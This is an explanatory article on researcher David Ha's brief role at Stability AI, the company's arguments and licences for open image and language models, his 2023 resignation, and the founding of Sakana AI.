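# David Ha at Stability AI, 2022–2023, and the founding of Sakana AI

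## What was David Ha's job at Stability AI?

David Ha is an artificial intelligence researcher who posts online as hardmaru and runs Sakana AI, a company he co-founded in Tokyo in 2023. He had spent most of the preceding years at Google. Between the two, he worked for some months at Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, apparently first as head of strategy and then as head of research. He started at some point between August 2022 and February 2023 and resigned in June 2023. His duties there are almost entirely undocumented, the date his title changed is unknown, and his list of research papers includes none from those months.

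### From the trading floor to Google Brain

Ha, a Canadian born in Hong Kong, holds degrees in engineering science and mathematical finance from the University of Toronto, according to the university's *David Ha named to Time100 AI 2025* (2025). As a student he worked in a lab close to Geoffrey Hinton's, when few people cared about neural networks. Technical jobs were scarce after the dot-com crash, and a library book on derivatives pricing led him to finance, as he recalled in Lux Capital's *How an anonymous blog during the neural network winter led to Japan's...*, a podcast interview with one of Sakana's investors. He then traded derivatives for Goldman Sachs in Tokyo. According to Brown's *Sakana AI* (2026), a profile for Contrary Research, he spent eight years at the bank and finished as managing director and co-head of Japanese interest rates trading.

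Trading shaped how Ha thinks about AI. A bank as large as Goldman moves the price of a bond by buying it, so its traders must account for their own effect on the market. Ha thinks researchers who train a model on a fixed dataset overlook a similar effect, because outside the laboratory agents and their environment change each other. He read about machine learning and evolution at lunchtime in a private library above the trading floor. Since he could not publish under his own name, he put his experiments on an anonymous blog, otoro.net, named after a cut of tuna. With only one laptop, he could not beat the big laboratories on the standard tests, so he worked on ideas that nobody had tried.

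In one post, Ha added ordinary training to researcher Kenneth Stanley's method for evolving the structure of a neural network. Jeff Dean of Google wrote to him about that post, and Dean's colleague Douglas Eck wrote to him about Ha's experiments in machine-made art. They urged Ha, who was then unknown, to apply for the Google Brain Residency, a new programme that brought people from outside the usual doctoral route into Google's deep learning group. He joined in 2016.

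In 2018 he moved back to Japan and set up a small Google Brain research team in Tokyo. By his own account he worked there on "wacky ideas". Some involved evolutionary algorithms, which vary a set of candidates, keep those that score best and repeat. Others involved collective systems, in which many simple parts produce organised behaviour without central control. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists examples of both: a 2022 paper on soft robots whose modules coordinate without explicit messages to one another, and EvoJAX, a toolkit for running evolutionary searches quickly on AI chips. He also worked on very small neural networks. The agents in one 2020 paper played games from raw pixels with about 4,000 parameters.

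### Stability AI and its open model

Emad Mostaque and Cyrus Hodes founded Stability AI in 2019, and the company became widely known in August 2022 when it released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Its developers added random noise to images and trained the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text at each step. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could already produce images from text, but Stable Diffusion let anyone download its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

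Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and alter it. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights to itself, so people could use this closed model only through OpenAI's service and on its terms. Stable Diffusion is an open model because anyone can download its weights. It was released in two steps. *Import AI 300* (Clark, 2022), the 22 August issue of a newsletter on AI research, described a release to academics through an access scheme, with a public release to follow. On the same day, *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (Willison, 2022) announced that the model was out and called it "completely open source". Two weeks later, *Import AI 301* (Clark, 2022) reported that anyone could now get the weights for free.

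"Open source" is a looser label than "open model". An open model usually comes with a licence, which may forbid some uses. Willison also mentioned CC0, a set of terms that waives copyright, but those terms applied to the pictures people made with Stable Diffusion, not to the model's weights. An open model can also be offered as a paid service. Stability offered Stable Diffusion through its own website, DreamStudio, which was free at first and had billing terms that Willison found unclear.

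Investors valued the company at $1 billion that year in a $101 million seed round. BusinessCloud reports that Coatue Management and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. Clark called the company a "research collective" with access to a very large cluster of chips. Weights & Biases, introducing an interview with Mostaque, described it as a startup combined with a network of decentralised developer communities, for which Stability acted as a catalyst and supplied computing power. Because the organisation was so loose, Ha's senior title is a poor guide to what he ran. The size of his team, if he had one, is unknown.

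### When he joined, and as what

The month in which Ha joined Stability has to be inferred. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a preprint from August 2022, still lists Ha, a co-author, at Google Brain. Silicon UK's report on Sakana's launch in August 2023, *Influential Google Researcher Leaves To Co-Found 'Sakana AI'*, dates his departure from Google to 2022. This fits Ha's statement to Lux Capital that he spent six and a half years at Google, a period that, counted from 2016, ends in mid-2022 at the earliest. He was Stability's head of strategy by 9 February 2023, when the podcast Infinite Loops (2023) released an interview with him.

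Ha most likely changed jobs in the last months of 2022, after Stable Diffusion was released. The preprint alone isn't enough to confirm this, since authors often list the affiliation they had when they did the work. But no account of his career describes him as having helped make the first Stable Diffusion.

Ha's reasons for joining Stability AI are less clear. The show notes for his *Infinite Loops* episode list "Why David joined Stability AI" as the first topic but do not record his answer. They also list the advantages of open-source models, the relationship between complex systems and limited resources, and a book by Stanley, whose papers Ha had read in his lunch hours at Goldman. The company's openness or his old interests probably had something to do with the move, but that is a guess from a list of topics. There is no sign that he left Google in anger. He told Lux Capital that he had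 never regretted joining Google and thought it was the best place to be.

Jim O'Shaughnessy, the host of *Infinite Loops*, had an interest in the company. Infinite Loops (2022) had introduced him the previous October as the newly announced executive chair of Stability's board. A board chair would know the title of the company's head of strategy, so the notes are good evidence of that title. But O'Shaughnessy was less likely than an outside interviewer to draw out any doubts Ha had about the company.

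The second title comes from Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Head of Research Resigns From Startup* (27 June 2023), which lists Ha among the top executives the company had lost in recent weeks. If he held the two posts one after the other, he changed posts between the winter and June of 2023, but he may also have held both for a time. Silicon UK wrote in August 2023 that Ha left Google "to lead research" at Stability. The company may have recruited him for that, but the phrase is weak evidence for what he was doing in 2022, because a reporter writing in August 2023 would have had access to his most recent title. A later Reuters report on Sakana's first models, reprinted by OODA Loop, also gives only the research title.

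Ha's own description of the job is more modest than either title. Almost three years after founding Sakana, he told Disrupting Japan, a podcast about the country's startups, that he had worked at Stability "briefly", as a contractor and remotely from Japan. He was there for between four and eleven months, which fits "briefly". A contractor can hold an executive title, so his account and Bloomberg's do not conflict. But as a head of research working from Japan, eight or nine hours ahead of London, he was not running a laboratory in person each day.

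It is unclear what Ha directed in that role. After he left, Stability AI's *Expanding Our Leadership Team* named Robin Rombach, Joe Penna and Christian Laforte as the leaders of the company's scientific and research team. It is unknown whether any of them had reported to Ha. In the same post, the company counted nearly two dozen new products since March, including language models and the image generator SDXL 1.0. Some of that work probably took place during Ha's last months there, but no account of his time at the company connects him with a particular release, and his title alone is not enough to credit him with one.

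### The gap in his papers

Ha seems to have published no papers from his job at Stability AI, which would be unusual for a research job. dblp lists four preprints by him between February and August 2022, then nothing until March 2024, when he and colleagues posted a paper on merging models. No known paper gives Stability AI as his affiliation. However, the gap is not specific to his time at Stability, since about the last eight months of it came after he had resigned. A bibliography also leaves out internal reports, code and advice, which may have been most of what he produced as head of strategy.

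The preprint by Stanić and colleagues, the last before the gap, gives an idea of his research just before the move. It studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, using Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights off zombies, with 22 possible achievements. Stanić and colleagues first showed that a standard learning algorithm had been underrated. With better settings, its score rose from 4.6 to 10.3, about level with the 10.0 of the best agent in the original Crafter study. A version with a built-in memory and a different visual network reached 12.1. When they hid the on-screen inventory, the score of the agent without the built-in memory fell from 10.3 to 6.9. They concluded that agents had been using the inventory display as a scratchpad in place of a memory.

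The researchers then changed the colours or the numbers of objects between training and testing. The ordinary agents did badly. Agents that Stanić and colleagues had designed to attend to separate objects in the scene did better, and people could also see what those agents were attending to. None of this has much to do with making pictures from text, but a 2021 paper by Ha and Yingtao Tian, listed in dblp, had come closer to Stability's product. It used evolution to arrange coloured triangles until the image matched a phrase such as "a drawing of a cat".

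### How later biographies treat the job

Sakana AI's company page lists Ha as a former Google research scientist and, before that, a trader at Goldman Sachs. His entry doesn't mention Stability AI, although the entry for his co-founder Ren Ito does. Ito was Stability's chief operating officer from 2022, according to *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview published by Japan's science and technology agency, JST. Sakana AI's seed funding announcement lists two founding researchers, Takuya Akiba and Makoto Shing, as coming from Stability, but doesn't mention the company for Ha or Ito.

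Sakana was therefore not hiding the connection. The funding announcement lists two former employers for most people, and Ha's were Google Brain and Goldman Sachs, which left no room for Stability. Lack of space is a weaker explanation for the company page, which had room for a third employer and mentioned Ito's equally short time at Stability. Perhaps Ha considers a few months on contract too minor to mention. He also left Stability out when he described his career to Lux Capital, going from six and a half years at Google to "the startup space", although he cited Stable Diffusion as an example of what hobbyists do with other people's models.

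Other accounts also leave out Stability AI. The Star's *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech* (2025), an AFP report, describes Ha as a former Google Brain scientist and Goldman trader, and JST says he switched from finance to AI research. AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) does include Stability AI, describing him as formerly of Google Brain and Stability AI. Brown's profile for Contrary Research wrongly states that Ha worked at Google until he co-founded Sakana. Bloomberg's report of his resignation from Stability and Ha's own account to Disrupting Japan both contradict this. Sakana's company page could easily lead to the mistake, because Ha's entry gives no dates and lists no employer between Google and Sakana.

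## Why did Stability AI and Ha favour open models?

Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, favoured open models because he thought a few large companies would otherwise control a technology that everyone needed. He also thought Stability could make money by giving away general models and charging customers for adapted ones. Ha's reasons are harder to establish because his *Infinite Loops* interview appears to have no public transcript.

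### What the company released, and on what terms

Stability AI supplied computing power for the first Stable Diffusion and, in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, credited the work to a team from CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, led by Robin Rombach of Stability and Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway. The licence for the weights accordingly names Rombach, Esser and other contributors as the copyright holders, and does not mention the company.

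That licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is dated 22 August 2022, the day of the public release. It gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, alter and share the model. Stability's release announcement confirmed that this included commercial use. An attached list bans using the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass anyone or spread verifiable falsehoods in order to do harm. It also bans some uses that have little to do with pictures, such as giving medical advice or predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who shares an altered version must impose the same bans on its users.

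One clause also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". The copyright holders probably could not remotely restrict someone running the model on a disconnected computer. In practice, if they could find people who broke the rules, they could sue them.

Meyer (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that version 2.0 followed in late November 2022, barely three months after the original. The weights came under a revised licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated 24 November. The code had the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. The developers had replaced the part of the model that interprets the user's text, and had filtered adult images out of the training data. Within two weeks, Stability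 AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) introduced a version with "less restrictive dataset filtering".

Stability AI released its first StableLM language models on 19 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases open-source language model* (2023). They had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the company promised versions with 15 to 65 billion. Their Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, allows commercial use as long as people credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. It has no list of banned uses, so Stability AI set fewer rules for generating text than for generating pictures. StableLM is the only one of these releases that certainly came out during Ha's time at the company, since he may have joined before or after version 2.0.

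### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque traced his interest in open models to the Covid-19 pandemic. He told the podcast No Priors, in an episode of 16 February 2023, that some companies had refused him access to their models while he was running a project to make sense of research on the disease. He thought companies kept models closed partly because they feared misuse and partly to keep the profits. In a November 2022 interview with Weights & Biases, *Emad Mostaque*, he mocked the idea that people in San Francisco should decide when Indians were ready for the technology.

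Mostaque worried about what companies would do with models that only they controlled, and his main example was advertising. If Apple or Amazon gave its voice assistant a seductive voice and had it whisper that you should buy something, he said, you would probably buy more, and no rule prevented this. He thought people would see the need for such rules sooner if they could try the technology themselves. He conceded that Stability, too, had a lot of control over the developers it supported, because it decided who could use its cluster of about 4,000 AI chips. He wanted independent bodies and national computing centres to take over much of that role.

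Openness also lets people adapt a model to their own needs. Pre-training, the first stage of training, takes a huge amount of computing, but fine-tuning the finished model on a small set of new data takes relatively little. Mostaque's favourite example was DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject, such as the user's face, from as few as ten pictures. It needed 48 gigabytes of graphics memory when it appeared, and volunteers cut that to eight within three weeks. He expected models to be adapted for whole countries too. Someone had to build "the Japan model, or the India model", he told No Priors, and Stability was doing it. He thought governments would pay for such models as they pay for other infrastructure.

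The company emphasised outside scrutiny more when it addressed politicians. Stability AI (2023) sent a written submission to a US Senate subcommittee on 13 May, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the record of a hearing held three days later. The company argued that researchers and officials can test an open model, look for risks and develop safeguards, but may have to trust the developer of a closed one. It added that a bank or hospital could train its own copy of an open model on confidential records without showing them to another company. It compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's web servers and the flight controls of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

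The comparison with Linux overstates how transparent open models are. A programmer can read Linux's code and find the line that causes a fault, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them explains very little. Stability itself told the senators that a model's outputs can be difficult to explain or reproduce. Having the weights does help outsiders, because they can run tests that a company might not allow on its own service. But to find out what a model learned from, they also need its training data, which a developer can withhold while publishing the weights. Stability recognised this and argued for open datasets as well.

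Mostaque told Weights & Biases that only the "benchmark models", the general ones that others build on, had to be open. Stability would earn its money by adapting them for large customers. It had a deal with Eros, an Indian film company, to train models on Bollywood films and music, and those models could stay private. Free models, then, were also a way to attract customers.

His forecasts for open models changed quickly. In November 2022 he said that they would always be worse than closed ones, because anyone could take an open model, train it on better data and keep the result. By February he was telling No Priors that private companies could not keep up with Stability, and that it had more computing power available than Microsoft or Google. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in November that he knew of three clusters under construction, each about 15 times as powerful as Stability's.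 He was now counting government supercomputers, including a grant of seven million hours on Summit, one of the fastest in the United States, although a grant of time on a shared machine does not give a company control of it.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or switch it off, but with an open model it can only publish a better version and hope that people use it. Stable Diffusion's licence asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but someone who prefers the old one can keep it.

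A month after the release, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, asked the White House's national security adviser and its science office to act against "unsafe" releases of this kind, with export controls if necessary (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 304*). She complained that people could use Stable Diffusion to make extremely violent and sexual images because it lacked the controls that OpenAI had put on DALL-E 2. She also quoted a message in which Mostaque told users to make offensive images on their own chips once the model was out. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a hostile reply from a think tank, dates her request to 22 September. Export controls could have done little about Stable Diffusion itself, because people around the world had already been downloading it for a month.

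Mostaque rejected the charge that releasing the model was reckless. He told Weights & Biases that hostile states already had the chips to build such models, so secrecy mainly kept them from everyone else. OpenAI had once called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, he said, but others had since released similar models without catastrophe. He added that users of 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse, had had Stable Diffusion for ten weeks and had mostly made grotesque pictures that gave them nightmares. He expected laws and the rules of social networks to deal with people who used it to do harm.

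The point about hostile states does not address Eshoo's concern, which was what ordinary users could do at home. Ten weeks was also too short to judge by, and people who make illegal images have good reason to hide them. Mostaque's argument about laws is stronger, since existing laws against harassment and fraud apply whatever tool a person uses. But they work only after the harm is done, and only when someone can identify the culprit.

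Clark thought both sides had reasonable safety arguments. A company that keeps control of a model can limit the harms it foresees, while an open release may help a society get used to the technology and learn to resist its misuse. He had also suggested in August that restrictions partly undermine their own purpose. Google had not released its image generator and OpenAI had put filters on DALL-E 2, and he saw Stable Diffusion as a natural consequence. If he was right, a cautious company can only delay the spread of a capability, though the delay can still give others time to prepare.

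Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that checked finished images and blocked unsuitable ones. The downloadable version replaced blocked images with a picture of the singer Rick Astley, but Mostaque acknowledged that users could adjust the filter or turn it off. Stability had more control over its paid service, where it could block images on its own computers. After the first release, some staff were uncomfortable that people could use the model for pornography. The company decided not to release any more models of that kind itself, and some people were unhappy with the decision.

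Filtering the training data, as Stability did for version 2.0, is a better safeguard than filtering the output. A model trained without pornography is bad at making it, whereas a user can remove an output filter by deleting a few lines of code. But people can still fine-tune a model on the images its developers left out, using the same cheap methods that Mostaque praised, and the unfiltered first version remained available. Stability AI nevertheless cited data filtering to the Senate, along with its licence and the filters on its own services, as a way of preventing harmful images.

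Artists had a different complaint, about how the model was made. Axios reported in September 2022 that image generators had raised questions about rights to the pictures they were trained on, and concern for the jobs of illustrators and graphic designers. Mostaque replied that the models learn general principles and do not store copies, and that nobody can copyright a style. He was less comfortable when a user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one artist's work and released the result under that artist's name, without the artist's involvement. He told Weights & Biases that he was still struggling with how to prevent such cases without going to court.

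Stability offered to let artists opt out of future training. Mostaque told No Priors that this was harder than it sounded, because a picture that an artist removes from one website may also appear, with a caption, on a news site. In its Senate submission, the company promised to honour opt-out requests in the next Stable Diffusion releases, but maintained that training on public images was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. However, an opt-out doesn't change models that are already public. It also requires artists to find out that a company is using their work and then object, even though the company could have asked them first.

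### The pause letter

Mostaque signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kahn (2023) named him in *Fortune* among more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mostaque confirmed this in the Senate submission, where he gave the date as 22 March and described himself as one of the few chief executives in the industry to have signed.

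Four weeks later his company released StableLM. This did not conflict with the letter's terms. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers wanted to pause the training of models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time, but not all AI research or the use of existing products. StableLM had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than even GPT-3's 175 billion. Such a pause would have restrained Stability's largest competitors without affecting its own plans. That may have made the letter easier to sign, but Mostaque had been voicing the same worry for months. In November he had said that large models were probably dangerous and needed more oversight, while small ones in wide use were "not the issue". In February he proposed that developers should have to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

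Mostaque's belief that small models were catching up weakens this position. He liked to point out that a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT had outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If better data and training can make a small model as capable as one more than a hundred times its size, size is a poor guide to danger, and a small open model may eventually gain the capabilities that made the large closed ones alarming. He partly conceded this to No Priors, saying that small models were less dangerous but that combinations of them might not be safe.

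By May the company had allowed for some exceptions. Stability AI told the senators that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards". It suggested that the authorities consider security guidelines for their developers, and that cloud companies report very large training runs. Security guidelines would presumably include protecting the weights from theft, which makes sense only if the developer doesn't publish them. But the company did not say how powerful a model would have to be before it should stay closed.

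The senators who received the submission, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, soon complained about another open model. Meta had offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model was online. In a letter to Meta, announced on 6 June in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they objected that anyone could now get it "without monitoring or oversight". Stability had presented wide availability as a way to get more oversight, but the senators meant oversight by someone who could see what users were doing and stop them.

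### What Ha discussed on *Infinite Loops*

Ha's interview on *Infinite Loops* came out a week before Mostaque's appearance on *No Priors*. The show notes list "The advantages of open-source models" just before "We cannot predict the inventions of tomorrow". They also list two books that suggest how Ha may have connected the topics. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can foresee a discovery, because foreseeing it would mean having already made it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards a great invention rarely look like steps towards it, so people who pursue a fixed goal often miss them.

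These books suggest an argument for open models. If developers cannot know what a model will turn out to be good for, they should let as many people as possible experiment with it. This argument would suit Ha, who had made his name with odd experiments on one laptop, but it is reconstructed from two neighbouring topics and a reading list, and he may have argued something else. The same premise also supports caution, because harmful uses are as hard to foresee as good ones. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that other companies held their models back because they could not tell what people would do with them and so guarded against the worst case.

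Ha also talked about how complex systems relate to limited resources. According to the notes, his research explored how intelligence may emerge under such limits, which fits his earlier work on very small neural networks. Small models matter to the case for openness because published weights are of little use to people who cannot afford the hardware to run them. Mostaque also preferred efficient models to ever larger ones. It is unclear whether Ha thought efficiency could replace scale, or only that the large laboratories were neglecting efficiency.

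Another topic was "Modelling AI as an emergent system", which recalls the collective systems Ha had studied at Google. A week later Mostaque suggested that general intelligence might come from millions of models reflecting the diversity of humanity, rather than a single enormous one. This closely resembles Ha's topic, but the idea may not have come from Ha, because Mostaque had already told Weights & Biases in November that a million models would be better than one that could do everything.

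None of the listed topics concerns extinction risk, regulation or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The list ends with "MUCH more", so Ha may have touched on them. His views on these subjects while he was at Stability are unclear, and Mostaque's views are weak evidence of them. Mostaque signed both the pause letter and the Senate submission himself, but Ha was a contractor who stayed for less than a year and may not have agreed with either.

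## Why did Ha leave, and how did Sakana AI begin?

Ha resigned from Stability AI in June 2023. In July he founded Sakana AI with Llion Jones, a long-serving Google researcher, and Ren Ito, who had also just left Stability. A Stability spokesperson reportedly said that Ha left for personal reasons, and Ha seems never to have explained the decision in public. He probably already wanted his own company when he resigned, since he started Sakana so soon afterwards. Stability's troubles could also have given a senior employee reasons to leave, but there is no direct evidence that they influenced Ha.

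### The resignation

On 4 June, Forbes published an article accusing Mostaque of misleading people about himself and his company. Its reporters had interviewed more than 30 people. The next day, PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don't Add Up* (2023) recounted one complaint, that Mostaque had claimed credit for Stable Diffusion although university researchers had written the original program. Forbes also alleged that he had exaggerated his credentials and Stability's partnerships. Mostaque denied the allegations in a long blog post.

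Bloomberg Law reported on 27 June that Ha had resigned that month but did not give the day, so he may have decided to leave before the Forbes article appeared. Mostaque said that Ito, the chief operating officer, was "let go" in a broader shake-up: "We are reconstituting leadership as we scale."

The company's spokesperson, Motez Bishara, gave a gentler account by email, which two websites paraphrased in what appear to be rewrites of Bloomberg's report. According to Analytics Drift, Bishara said that Ha had left for personal reasons and Ito to pursue other interests. *Leadership Changes Shake Stability AI as Research Head and COO Resign* also mentions personal reasons but reports that Bishara described Ha as "on leave". That is probably a garbled version of "left", because the article also reports that Ha had resigned. Neither website quotes the email, so Bishara's exact words are uncertain.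 Ha declined to comment.

The two accounts of Ito's exit conflict, unless "other interests" was a polite way to describe a dismissal. Mostaque's version is better documented, since Bloomberg quoted him, and as chief executive he would have known what happened. But he also had a reason to present the exit as his own decision, because Forbes had attacked his credibility three weeks earlier and he would have looked stronger replacing his executives than losing them. He gave similar explanations for other departures. In August, according to DailyAI's *Stability AI under pressure as senior staff leave* (2023), he said "Of course there's churn" and blamed a poor "cultural fit". The following March he told Fortune that he had chosen some leaders badly and that they "were fired", but he did not name them. He is not known to have claimed that he dismissed Ha.

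The resignation may also have been a smaller event than the headlines suggested, since Ha was by his own account a contractor and may simply have ended a contract. *Leadership Changes* dates his arrival to October 2022 and credits him with an important role in recruiting staff as well as leading research. The article is a rewritten news story and therefore weak evidence, but an October arrival fits what else is known of his movements and would mean he stayed about eight months.

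### Was it the management?

Many other senior people left Stability within about a year of joining. Christian Cantrell, a vice president who had come from Adobe, left in March 2023 to start his own business. Daniel Jeffries, the chief information officer, who had joined the previous September, had left by June. According to UKTN (2023), the news site Sifted counted ten senior departures by August. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI General Counsel, HR Chief Depart From Startup* (2023) reported two more in October, less than two months after the company presented both executives in a press release about its leadership team.

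When Ha resigned, Mostaque was planning to expand the workforce to more than 185, so these departures did not mean that the company was shrinking. But the people who left so soon included much of the senior team, and some of them blamed the way he ran the company. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) cites an August Bloomberg report that a disorganised culture under Mostaque had driven away several senior hires. It also reveals that Coatue, one of Stability's two main investors, wrote to the company in October to demand Mostaque's resignation. Coatue blamed his leadership for the loss of several senior managers, but it was by then in open conflict with him, so its letter is less convincing than the accounts of people who had worked there.

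The fullest of those accounts, *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), came out only after Mostaque resigned in March 2024. It drew on interviews with 20 people, including investors and former employees, and on hundreds of pages of documents. One former employee said that there was "literally no structure in place", and that staff in London might work on a marketing strategy one day and something completely different the next. In December 2022, employees had to make excuses to investors while nobody could find Mostaque, who later said he regularly went "off the grid" for a few days to reset. By the end of January 2023, Coatue's board representative had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive.

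Ha was probably at Stability while all this happened, but it is hard to know how much of it reached him. Working from Japan, he would have missed the daily confusion of the London office. But remote staff depend more on clear instructions, and Mathews and Garfinkle thought that the large number of people working remotely had made the disorder worse. Börsen-Zeitung lists Ha among executives who left shortly after joining, but this does not show that he shared the others' complaints, which were not all the same. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the company's audio work, resigned in November because he disagreed with its approach to copyright.

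### Was it the money?

The most alarming figures about Stability's finances date from after Ha's resignation and became public even later. In November 2023, Bergen and Metz reported that the company had been spending about $8 million a month on bills and payroll. Its revenue in August was $1.2 million, according to a post Mostaque later deleted. Intel had invested just under $50 million in October through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

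The best-known figures come from an internal forecast of October 2023, which Forbes described after Mostaque left the following March. According to The Decoder, Stability expected revenue of $11 million for the year against costs of $153 million. Computing accounted for $99 million of the costs, according to Data Center Dynamics. The forecast costs averaged nearly $13 million a month, well above the $8 million that Bergen and Metz had reported. Unpaid bills may explain some of the difference. Stability had underpaid Amazon's July cloud computing bill by $1 million, and did not plan to pay the $7 million it owed for August on time.

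The forecast was made after Ha resigned, so it cannot have been his reason for leaving. The missed payments to Amazon also began after he left, with the July bill. But Mathews and Garfinkle found that investors had already pressed Mostaque to raise more money in early 2023, and that the company met several funds without reaching a deal. By about June, its cash was running low again as computing costs rose. Ha might have noticed this sooner than most, since as head of research he needed the computers, but nothing shows whether he saw the accounts or had trouble getting computing time.

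### Did he leave to start a company?

Ha's next move is better evidence of his motives than anything reported about Stability. Within two months of resigning, he founded Sakana with Jones, who had worked at Google for almost 12 years. The two probably discussed the idea before June, although people can agree to start a company quickly. Ha may still have decided to leave before he looked for something else to do.

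Ito's exit complicates this explanation. If Mostaque did dismiss him, Ito did not leave Stability to start Sakana, though he may already have been thinking about it. Mostaque could have dismissed him because he found out about the plan. Or Ito may have joined Ha because he suddenly needed a job. Both possibilities fit the dates, but there is no evidence for either.

Ha's plan for a company is also consistent with the spokesperson's account. "Personal reasons" could cover a family matter, exhaustion or the wish to work for himself, and companies often use the phrase to avoid saying more. Ha was well enough and had enough time to start a business that summer, but he could still have had a private reason for leaving Stability AI.

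In a later interview with Disrupting Japan, Ha mentioned his job at Stability but did not give a reason for leaving. Ito's 2025 interview with JST was about Sakana and attracting researchers to Tokyo, and neither the interview nor the accompanying profile explains why he left Stability.

### The launch

Ha and Jones announced Sakana in August 2023 in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, which Newsio's *Google A.I. researcher says he left to build a startup* reprinted. Jones, the better known of the two, was one of eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. He was the last of the eight to leave Google.

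Jones blamed his departure on "big company-itis". He said he bore Google no ill will, but bureaucracy had made him feel unable to get anything done. He had spent his days trying to get access to data and computing resources. He also thought Google was organising the whole company around language models, which left less room for other ideas. At Sakana, he and Ha wanted to try methods inspired by nature instead of building one enormous model.

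Ha criticized OpenAI for "becoming so big and a bit bureaucratic" and saw little difference between it and groups inside Google. He expected language models to be part of the future but did not want Sakana to be just another company with one. The report contained no criticism of Stability from him.

Ha's remarks about bureaucracy were aimed at organisations that had grown too large and had too many procedures, not at Stability. Stability had fewer than 200 employees, and its former staff complained that it had too little structure. Ha may have wanted to avoid both problems, but he publicly discussed only bureaucracy. He might also have kept quiet about Stability, which he had just left, out of courtesy or because his contract required it.

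CNBC's report did not mention Ito, although JST and Sakana both count him as one of the three founders. He may have joined after the interview, or CNBC may have been more interested in the two former Google researchers. Ito began his career at Japan's foreign ministry in 2001, where he worked on security and trade negotiations and interpreted for the prime minister. From 2015 he was an executive at Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, in charge of its overseas business. He later told JST that foreign investors had often doubted whether Sakana could find good researchers in Japan.

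### The first staff and the seed round

At the time of the CNBC interview, Sakana had one recruit, a part-time researcher from academia. When asked whether anyone else had come from Google, Ha said, "Not yet." In January 2024, when Sakana AI announced its first large investment, it listed a founding team of nine. Three of the newcomers, Yujin Tang, Robert Lange and Tarin Clanuwat, had worked at Google Brain or Google DeepMind. Tang had worked with Ha on the Crafter study in 2022.

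The team included four people from Stability: Ha, Ito, Takuya Akiba and Makoto Shing. Akiba had also worked at Preferred Networks and Shing at Rinna, both Japanese AI companies. The announcement did not include Akiba's and Shing's roles at Stability or the dates they moved. Since Sakana's only recruit in August was an academic, they probably joined between then and January. If so, the four did not leave Stability together to set up a rival. Ha reportedly helped recruit Stability's staff, so he may have hired Akiba and Shing there, but that is a guess.

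The new investment was a $30 million seed round led by Lux Capital, with backing from Khosla Ventures, OpenAI's earliest institutional investor. Lux had earlier invested in Runway, which had helped create Stable Diffusion. The Japanese investors included Sony and the telecommunications companies NTT and KDDI. Sakana said that, to its knowledge, no other AI start-up founded in Japan had won the support of leading Silicon Valley investors so early.

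Sakana raised $30 million in its seed round, less than a third of what Stability had raised in its own 15 months earlier. At the rate Stability was spending in October 2023, $30 million would have lasted less than four months. Sakana needed a cheaper way to do research to make the money last longer.

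## What did Sakana AI carry over from Stability AI?

Sakana is known to have taken from Stability both models it had released and two of the people who had made them. Sakana built its first models in 2024 by merging existing ones, including some from Stability. Ha may also have learned something at Stability about open models and the cost of computing, but he has not said so. His interest in evolution and in working under tight limits began before he worked there.

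### Merging two models

Model merging makes a new model by combining the weights or layers of existing ones. A few weeks after the seed round, Ha brought it up with Lux Capital as an example of something hobbyists find that laboratories miss. A hobbyist blends the weights of two Stable Diffusion models at random. It "doesn't make any sense", Ha said, but the pictures look good, so the hobbyist posts the new model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and other people build on it.

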